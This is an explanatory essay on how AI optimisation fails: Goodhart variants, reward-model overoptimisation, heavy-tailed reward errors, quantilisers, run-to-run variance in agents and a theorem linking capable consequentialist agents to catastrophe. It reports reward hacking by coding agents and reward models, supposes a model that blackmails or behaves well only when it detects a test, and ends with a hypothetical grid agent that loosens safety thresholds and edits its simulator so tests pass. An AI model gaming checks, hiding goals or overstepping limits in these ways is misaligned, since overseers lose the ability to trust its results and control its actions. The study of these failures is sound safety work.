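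The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is essentially the optimiser's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball coach who picks players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably play better than average, but less well than their height suggests.

In the extremal variant, optimisation leads to conditions where the proxy and the goal are no longer related in the usual way. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers allowed for, so its readings stop predicting damage when the damage is worst.

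The causal variant occurs when acting on a relationship changes it. A company might use a model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, and then build so many that they slow the wind and make the model wrong.

The adversarial variant arises only when someone else has different aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, officials paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them and collect the reward.

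The extremal and causal variants are the main concern, because accidents can happen without an adversary and the regressional variant alone is too mild to cause a disaster. *Embedded Agency* adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the system's behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

### Reward models that people optimise too hard

Much of the experimental evidence comes from training chat models. A developer asks people which of two answers they prefer and trains a reward model to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for people's preferences, and optimising too hard for it is called overoptimisation.

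Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and a simpler one called best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

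They measured how far optimisation had moved the model with the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. For best-of-$n$ it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

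The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The gold score rises to a peak and then falls on both curves. The best-of-$n$ curve returns to its starting level at twice its peak distance, and the reinforcement-learning curve at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. Beyond that point the model gives worse answers than it did before optimisation, while its proxy score may still be rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000.

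Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall, because it would let the gold score keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall, and most of $\beta$, to the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when answers become longer than people want. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

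Other methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

All of Gao and colleagues' models belonged to the GPT-3 family, which is now very old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and worked out how hard a developer should optimise for a given amount of data. The best achievable gain, they found, is roughly proportional to

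$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line, though a plain logarithm did almost as well.

Taken literally, the formula implies that the gain grows very slowly with more data. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion comparisons to double the gain. A hundred times as much data justifies raising $K$ by only about 4.6, which for best-of-$n$ means choosing among roughly 100 times as many answers.

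Other work from 2026 finds gaps between proxy and goal in more practical settings:

- *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of overoptimisation to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies.
- In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model answered questions about charts and earned reward only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold and its accuracy 1.1-fold.
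- *SpecBench* (2026) reports that coding agents raised their measured score without any real gain in 73.8% of evaluations on one benchmark, Kernel-Bench, and 46.8% on another, ALE-Bench. The gap between measured and real performance widened as agents took more steps.

In *SpecBench*, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate of such failures on Kernel-Bench, at 70.5%, but the largest average gap. A low failure rate is therefore poor evidence that the failures are small. The worst outcomes in any of these experiments were bad answers and useless programs, so the experiments support the mechanism but don't show how much harm it can do.

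### Errors with heavy tails

Developers commonly guard against overoptimisation by penalising the model for its KL divergence from the original. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

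Suppose the original model's answers score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ of at least 1, so their average score is 1.5. Suppose the very high scores are pure error, perhaps because some odd string of characters makes the reward model score answers too highly. A new model behaves like the original, except that it produces answers scoring above some high threshold $t$ with probability $1/t$. This doubles the average score to about 3.

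| Threshold $t$ | Original probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 in a million | 0.00003 |

With heavy tails, the penalty for using extreme answers shrinks as the answers become more extreme. If the scores followed a standard bell curve, the penalty would grow instead, and the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 50 at a threshold of 100 and about 5,000 at 10,000. A model with heavy-tailed scores can therefore reach any average score at almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but the theorem shows only that optimisation may achieve nothing. A real catastrophe would also require the extreme answers to do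 serious harm.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error in a score follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value has, then among the highest-scoring options, higher scores tend to go with lower true values.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see whether their scores had heavy tails. The scores mostly looked close to normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the KL divergence by more than 13 but barely changed the average score. These results suggest that heavy tails were not a problem for those two models, but they provide little evidence about rewards such as trading profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed.

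Light tails guarantee a good result only if the errors are also independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the reward model makes errors only on options whose true value is within one standard deviation of the average, and scores all others correctly. The errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero. Yet a very high score almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a large error, because options that deserve such a score are much rarer. A system therefore ends up with an option at most one standard deviation better than average, however hard it searches. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and value also explains the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores.

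A developer could remove the heavy tail by capping the reward, but this is dangerous if the real stakes are heavy-tailed. A capped reward gives a trading agent no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a merely bad one.

### Optimising less hard

A developer can limit over-optimisation by stopping early. This would have worked in most of Gao and colleagues' experiments, and a KL penalty did no better, since the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. But the proxy score doesn't show when the gold score has peaked, so to know when to stop, someone has to check the results against an independent measure, such as fresh human judgements.

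Developers can also retrain the reward model on new comparisons during optimisation. If Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula holds in every round, splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. Each extra round therefore adds less, and going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from retraining.

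Another approach is to lower the scores of unfamiliar options. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that a reward model must be reliable on the options that optimisation will lead to. Accuracy on existing comparisons does not establish this. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that pessimism about unfamiliar answers can improve on ordinary best-of-$n$. The approach depends on a good measure of unfamiliarity and, like restricting an agent to recorded actions, can rule out excellent options.

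A developer can keep the KL approach but replace the KL divergence with a stricter measure. Because the KL divergence is an average, it was only 0.08 in the first row of the table, even though the answers there became 10,000 times more probable. The related Rényi divergences give more weight to large increases in probability. The Rényi divergence of order 2 would be 4.6, 9.2 and 13.8 for the three rows, so it rises as the answers become more extreme, whereas the KL divergence falls. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a limit of this kind keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. It also outperformed a KL limit in their experiments, but some of these used rewards that they had deliberately made heavy-tailed.

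Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser, which limits how much the system can increase the probability of any single action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the designer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. The system then ranks the actions by estimated utility and chooses at random from the top 1%, in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

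No action can become more than 100 times as probable as it was in the trusted distribution. If $\gamma(a)$ is the trusted probability of action $a$, $\pi(a)$ is the quantiliser's, $q$ is the fraction it chooses from, and $c(a)$ is any cost that is never negative, then

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

With $q = 0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be under the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it.

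Suppose a burst vessel costs £50 million. With ten dangerous recipes among the 10,000, choosing at random has an expected cost of £50,000. Choosing at random from the top 1%, which contains 100 recipes, has an expected cost of £5 million in the worst case, where all ten dangerous recipes are among them. A system that takes the recipe with the highest yield could have an expected cost of £50 million. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee on cost achieves a higher expected utility.

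The guarantee reduces performance. If the estimated yields follow a bell curve, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10,000 averages about 3.85. The quantiliser therefore gives up about 30% of the estimated gain, though some of that gain would have been estimation error. It also can't choose an excellent action that the trusted distribution rules out.

A small risk may still be too large after a quantiliser multiplies it by 100. If the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantiliser may cause one every 10,000 decisions, and the chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 decisions could reach 63%. The increase can be larger when an accident requires a specific sequence of actions. In a sequence of three, each action may become 100 times more probable, and the whole sequence a million times more probable. MIRI acknowledges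 that quantilisers do badly in repeated games and that a great deal depends on the choice of trusted distribution.

In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, an advocate of risk-averse AI wrote that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem. But best-of-$n$ already comes close to one. If a developer draws 100 answers from a trusted model and keeps the one with the highest score, no answer can become more than 100 times as probable, so the same bound applies. For the largest search Gao and colleagues ran, the multiplier would be 60,000 instead of 100. With 100 draws, the average estimate is slightly lower than the quantiliser's, at 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.

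## Failures that differ from one run to the next

If the plant's software overrates a recipe, it will choose that recipe every time someone runs it on the same data. Language models are less predictable. A developer who asks one the same question 100 times will often get several different answers, and best-of-$n$ relies on this variation. An agent may therefore fail at a task on one run and succeed on the next. Such failures look more like bad luck than like a plan, and some researchers take them as a clue to how very capable AI will go wrong.

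### Bias and variance

Suppose a coding agent attempts the same repair many times, and a particular unit test passes in a fraction $p$ of the runs. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The agent's error on this test is the average squared distance from a perfect result, which is $1-p$. It has two parts. The squared bias is the squared distance between the average result and a perfect one, and the variance is the average squared distance between each result and the average:

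$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} \;=\; \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that is variance, summed over all the questions $i$ in a test:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same errors on every run, and 1 if its average result is right and all its errors are departures from that average. An agent that always fails the same ten tasks in 100 has an error-incoherence of 0, while one with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.9.

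On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, $p$. So if an agent improves from passing each test 50% of the time to passing each test 90% of the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Similarly, when we compare two models, the one that passes more often can have higher error-incoherence but lower variance.

| | Error | Error-incoherence | Variance | Bias² |
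| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.240 |
| Model B | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

Model B is far more "incoherent" than model A, even though A's results have more than twice the variance. Variance makes up a high share of B's error only because B has almost no bias.

Hägele and colleagues measure variance by asking one trained model the same question repeatedly, whereas statistics textbooks usually describe the variance that comes from training a model repeatedly on different data. The answers vary because the model makes random choices as it writes and, in the multiple-choice tests, because the researchers change the worked examples in the prompt. Their main measure for those tests uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squares, but they got similar results with squares.

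### From a survey to an experiment

In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, citing as evidence a small survey that Hägele and colleagues also describe. Four people listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. In every category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

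The survey measured opinions about coherence, a vague word that its instructions explained in several ways, including how well a single fixed goal accounts for what an entity does and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat fits the first description well because its goal is simple. One commenter in the later debate agreed that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is also far more capable.

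The 2026 study replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele and colleagues tested models that were current in summer 2025, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, and took at least 30 samples per question. The tests were of three kinds:

- Multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The leading models gave a probability for each option, so that an unsure model could spread its answer over several.
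- For coding, the models tried to repair 500 real software faults from SWE-bench, and the researchers recorded which unit tests passed.
- Safety questions asked, for example, whether a model would accept changes to its training objective or object to being disconnected.

On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every sample. The researchers chose that example because it had some of the highest variance in the data. They also removed the answer options from the safety questions and measured how widely the models' free-text answers differed in meaning. This method measures variance but not bias, because an open question has no single target answer for comparison.

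### Longer runs and larger models

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions for every model and kind of task. Models think longer about hard questions, so the researchers separated the effect of length from that of difficulty by splitting the samples for each question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. Coding runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

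Making more mistakes on harder tasks need not mean that variance accounts for a larger share of the error. A test that an agent fails on every run adds to its bias but not its variance, so harder tasks could just as well have lowered error-incoherence. This answers a commenter's objection that the main result is obvious because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks.

It is less clear that length causes the inconsistency. A model that takes an unusual line of thought may both reason for longer and reach an unusual answer. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. If length itself were the problem, we'd expect error-incoherence to rise.

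The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. Error-incoherence fell with model size on the easy groups. On the hardest group it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate on every group. As size increased, bias fell at similar rates on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error. Gemma 3 models also became somewhat more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, while Llama 3 models did not.

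Error-incoherence increased most clearly with size in small models that the researchers trained to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser took downhill steps of equal length towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl that was much steeper in some directions than in others. The models, which had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict each step as a string of digits. They then took 2,048 steps on their own from each of 4,096 starting points. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues infer that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

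This experiment measured how unevenly a model performs across different starting points, whereas the other tests measure how much a model varies when the situation stays the same. The models always wrote the most probable digit, so a model that started twice from the same point would take essentially the same path both times.

### Averaging several answers

Anyone who can repeat a question can reduce the variance by averaging the answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. With $E$ answers in a group, the variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ and the bias did not change:

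$$\text{error}_E = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

For model B in the table, averaging nine answers would cut the error from 0.03 to 0.006, a fall of 80%. For model A, it would cut the error only from 0.30 to about 0.247, because most of A's error is the same every time. High error-incoherence is an advantage here because a simple remedy, averaging, will work.

Averaging is harder to use on actions. A hospital could ask a model nine times whether a patient is fit to go home and average the answers, but it cannot average the results of nine discharges. In a long task, the agent's first action also changes the situation in which it chooses the next. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually builds up over such a sequence unless something corrects it, and that an agent often cannot undo what it has done and try again. An operator could still have several copies of the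 model vote before each important step, but that would take time and money, and someone would have to know in advance which steps were important.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

The study started an argument on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a writer called RobertM made three main complaints.

One criticism was about the word "incoherence", which the study first used for the share of a model's error that comes from variance. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is one that cannot carry out a plan. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all its error is variance, so the study's measure would rate it as highly incoherent, but it makes so few errors that it could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. The same measure would rate a broken model that gives the same answer to every question as perfectly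 coherent.

Another commenter added that varying one's behaviour is often the best strategy. For example, someone playing rock, paper, scissors against a good opponent should choose at random. Varied behaviour in general is therefore not evidence that a system lacks a goal, though this point doesn't affect the measurements on questions that have right answers.

RobertM next complained that the abstract selectively highlighted the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, although error-incoherence fell or stayed level with size in most of the others. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also argued that the imitation optimisers were irrelevant to misaligned goals, because the large bias of the smallest ones came from a lack of ability rather than from a different goal.

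The last complaint was about extrapolating from these models to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The study notes that systems which optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of the same general kind. RobertM replies in his post that the same is true of systems that can write English or do arithmetic, and developers build those by training for these abilities. AI companies are now working hard to train agents that can pursue difficult goals for a long time.

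One of the researchers agreed that the term "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The researcher distinguished this from the number of errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single run fit together, neither of which the study measured. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

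Hägele and colleagues later revised their paper and the accompanying blog post. The conference abstract refers to an AI's "incoherence", which the later version of the paper calls "error-incoherence". The blog post originally described the results as "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and now describes them as "a piece of evidence". Hägele and colleagues also narrowed a line about scale not implying "supercoherence" to one about errors. The revised post says that model intelligence and error-incoherence have an "inconsistent relationship", and that the need for well-defined targets limits what the method can show about hidden or open-ended goals.

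The researchers kept their central argument. One of them replied to RobertM that companies are trying to reduce errors of every kind, which leaves open whether the remaining errors will be mostly bias or mostly variance. On this view, measured trends are a better guide to very capable systems than thought experiments, because performance trends in small models have often held for much larger ones. The errors of a model that secretly pursued its own goal would count as bias, because the model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

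David Johnston defended the study in the comments on other grounds. People often worry that an AI's skills will carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do. A system like that should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin. If capable models mostly fail inconsistently, that is some evidence against this worry. Johnston thought the evidence was extremely weak but worth trying to collect.

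RobertM seems right about the word and mostly right about model size. The clear increases came from the survey, which measured opinions, and the experiment with imitation optimisers, which measured variation between starting points. In ordinary language models, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and followed a noisy trend on hard ones. These results support the modest claim that scale alone will probably not eliminate error-incoherence, but not a general rule that more intelligent systems are more incoherent. There was much less disagreement about length, and RobertM wrote that the paper could have honestly reported that result.

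The argument about hidden goals is harder to settle, because a trend in test errors can't rule out such goals, however many samples it rests on. A model that behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test would make only ordinary mistakes in the test, and those might well vary from run to run. Its hidden goal would show up as bias only if researchers measured the model in a situation where it acted on that goal.

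### Measuring the reliability of agents

Variance between runs is a practical problem for anyone who uses an agent. Rabanser and colleagues measure it with a score for outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction $p$ of its runs, the task scores $1 - 4p(1-p)$, which falls as the variance $p(1-p)$ rises. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, a task it passes in four of five runs scores only 0.36, and a task it passes half the time scores 0. An agent that fails the same tasks in every run scores as high as one that passes every task, so the score doesn't measure how often the agent succeeds.

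This is one of twelve measures in four groups. The others assess whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, whether it copes with faults and reworded requests, whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and how often and how badly it breaks rules. The 15 models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and the most recent include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 general tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

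Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The models became better at estimating their own chance of success, but outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can attempt a task in more ways. This fits the mixed results on model size that Hägele and colleagues found by a different method.

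On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and serious violations were rare. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists safety scores of 1.00 and 0.96 on the two benchmarks, but consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84. An agent can therefore become safer by this measure while remaining quite unpredictable. One weakness of the safety scores is that another language model judged the violations.

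Newer models' results still vary from one run to the next. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five models five times on each of 50 long professional tasks and sorted every result into pass, partial or fail. The share of tasks on which a model's results fell into more than one band ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

They also analysed public results for five models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line. Depending on the model, between 27% and 42% of tasks were passed on some runs and failed on others. Of the 180 passes on a first run, 68 were followed by at least one failure in the next four runs, including 21 of Fable 5.1's 43. Some later failures are to be expected because the comparison starts from runs that went well, much as with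 the optimiser's curse. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than their predecessors on Terminal-Bench, but the differences could be due to chance, and Opus 5.5 varied more than Opus 5 on the professional tasks.

An average score can hide nearly all of the variation between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, five times on 32 coding scenarios. Its overall quality score barely changed, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.9, but on 16 of the scenarios it passed some runs and failed others. It passed 15 scenarios every time and failed one every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends sorting tasks into those an agent always, sometimes and never solves, and comparing the average success rate with the share of tasks solved on every run.

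Some failures repeat from one run to the next. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks. In a group of tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of the tasks. Agents that succeeded on some attempts but not others could also have scored this low, but the benchmark's results also show the same failures recurring across attempts, so running these agents again or averaging their answers would help little.

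Five runs are also too few to measure variation well. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 on 87 tasks, 25% had mixed results. When they ran it again on 50 of those tasks, chosen at random within categories, 46% did. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents by Bjarnason and colleagues, who found that detecting a 2-point gain in the average success rate on 500 tasks takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

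Safety tests can easily miss a failure that happens on only some runs. An agent that fails 45% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through five runs without a failure. Over 30 runs, an agent that fails about 10% of the time has the same chance. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs will probably not appear in any test of ordinary length. Variance therefore makes a failure easier to correct by repetition, but harder to discover before an agent goes into use than a failure that happens on every run.

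### What variance can reveal about a failure

If an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task, it can do the task, and its instructions and training do not alone determine the result. Something small, such as a random choice of word near the start, makes the difference. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Bjarnason and colleagues traced coding runs and found that they diverge within the first few per cent of their text. Checks, votes and second attempts are sensible remedies for such failures. If the agent fails in the same way every time, the fault is more likely to be in its training, its instructions or its objective, and someone has to find it.

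Variance is a much poorer guide to purpose. Suppose a model had a 22% chance of blackmailing someone in every run of every test, the same rate of misbehaviour that Kutasov and colleagues set out to reduce. Blackmail is clearly purposeful, yet the model's error-incoherence would be 0.78.

The share of error that comes from variance also depends on which tasks researchers choose. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, the first between what a model does and its training objective, and the second between that objective and what people intended. They believe their tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind, because a multiple-choice question or a unit test has a clear right answer. They therefore could not have detected a failure like that of software that takes nurses from the wards because its score omits patients. The software would do this on every run, so its error would be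 almost all bias. Hägele and colleagues expect such failures to dominate wherever the objective is poor, once better models have reduced the other kinds of error, and they conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals deserves relatively more attention.

Nor does error-incoherence contain any information about how bad a failure is. Suppose an agent at the chemical plant causes a loss of $L$ pounds in a fraction $f$ of its runs and no loss in the rest, and the target is no loss at all. Measured in squared pounds, the error is $fL^2$ and the variance is $f(1-f)L^2$, so

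$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{f(1-f)L^2}{fL^2} = 1-f$$

Error-incoherence does not depend on the size of the loss, which cancels out of the calculation. If the agent fails once in 100 runs, its error-incoherence is 0.99 whether the failure spoils a £500 batch or bursts a £50 million vessel.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure severity separately. They record how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious each violation is, counting a low-severity violation as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. This score can still hide large differences in severity. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. And because the scale stops at "high", an agent that wrongly refunds a large sum could receive the same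 score as one that destroys a company's only copy of its records. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would obscure rare but catastrophic failures.

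## When a random error becomes a catastrophe

An agent that bursts a vessel once in 100 runs is dangerous, but it is less clear that random errors in general can do such damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that catastrophic risk comes from competence. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective causes a catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe. If those conditions hold in real deployments, random errors are the least worrying kind of failure.

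### The case that random behaviour is safe

In Marklund and colleagues' model, a reward function $r^*$ with values from −1 to 1 represents how strongly a designer prefers some outcomes to others. The agent gets a proxy, $\hat{r}$, that scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. Marklund and colleagues call such an objective consequentialist. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

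Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best expected result from a policy that contains no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and stay down. The primordial value, $\bar{V}$, is the best expected result from an agent that knows its environment but maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot like this might rearrange the world into an arbitrary pattern, with terrible results for people. They focus on cases where $\bar{V}$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is well above it. They set a safety threshold, $V^\dagger$, between the two and call any expected result below it catastrophic.

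The threshold can never be higher than $V_0$, so the best uninformed policy is safe by definition. The theorem itself concerns the capable agent. If that agent is to stay above the threshold, its proxy must contain at least this much information about the designer's true preferences:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar{V}+\bar{\sigma}/2)\Big)$$

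Here $p_{\text{att}}$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the average probability that a capable agent could produce it by trying. The other factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\bar{V}+\bar{\sigma}/2$, where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of results under the primordial baseline.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline term is 0.001. The divergence is then

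$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 3.98 \text{ bits}$$

The designer has to supply about 4 million bits (half a megabyte) if the attainability is one in a million, and about 4 trillion bits (half a terabyte) if it is one in a trillion. A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so a reward model would need at least 4 million choices in the first case and 4 trillion in the second.

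A simplified version shows where the multiplication comes from. Outcomes fall into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable, but the designer does not know which. The proxy must therefore pick out a good outcome in every group, which takes about 4 bits per group. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives.

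The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned one outcome was terrible would learn nothing about another that differed by a single line in a log file. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with identical rewards within each group and independent rewards across groups. The bound has the same form but now uses the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

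That may be right for narrow groups, but it is doubtful for broad ones. Power grid operators might regard "an ordinary year without a major blackout" as a single group, and a capable agent could probably attain it in most environments. If even one group has an attainability of a half, the bound in the example drops from 4 million bits to 8 bits. With a bound that low, the theorem gives no reason to think that writing a safe objective is impossible, though it may still be hard.

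Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited capability can help. They start with the best uninformed policies and let the agent favour those with high proxy reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting point. If the uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice, some proxy and some strength of optimisation give an expected result above $V_0$, however few bits the proxy may contain. They call this Goldilocks' law. It fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in chat models and supports methods such as quantilisers, but it does not specify how much optimisation is right.

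The theory also does not cover most of the AI systems now in use. Developers usually train a model by reinforcement learning, stop early and freeze its weights before anyone uses it. Such a model does not explicitly maximise an objective while it runs, and Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when it is safe to future research.

### Competent agents that occasionally err

The robot on the floor is harmless because it cannot do anything, and few companies would deploy it. The agents they do deploy are competent most of the time, so people give them access to things that matter.

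Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for managing a power grid. They argue that an agent acting at random would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because it would need considerable skill even to produce a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that reviewers accept. In their dangerous case, a skilled agent earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass.

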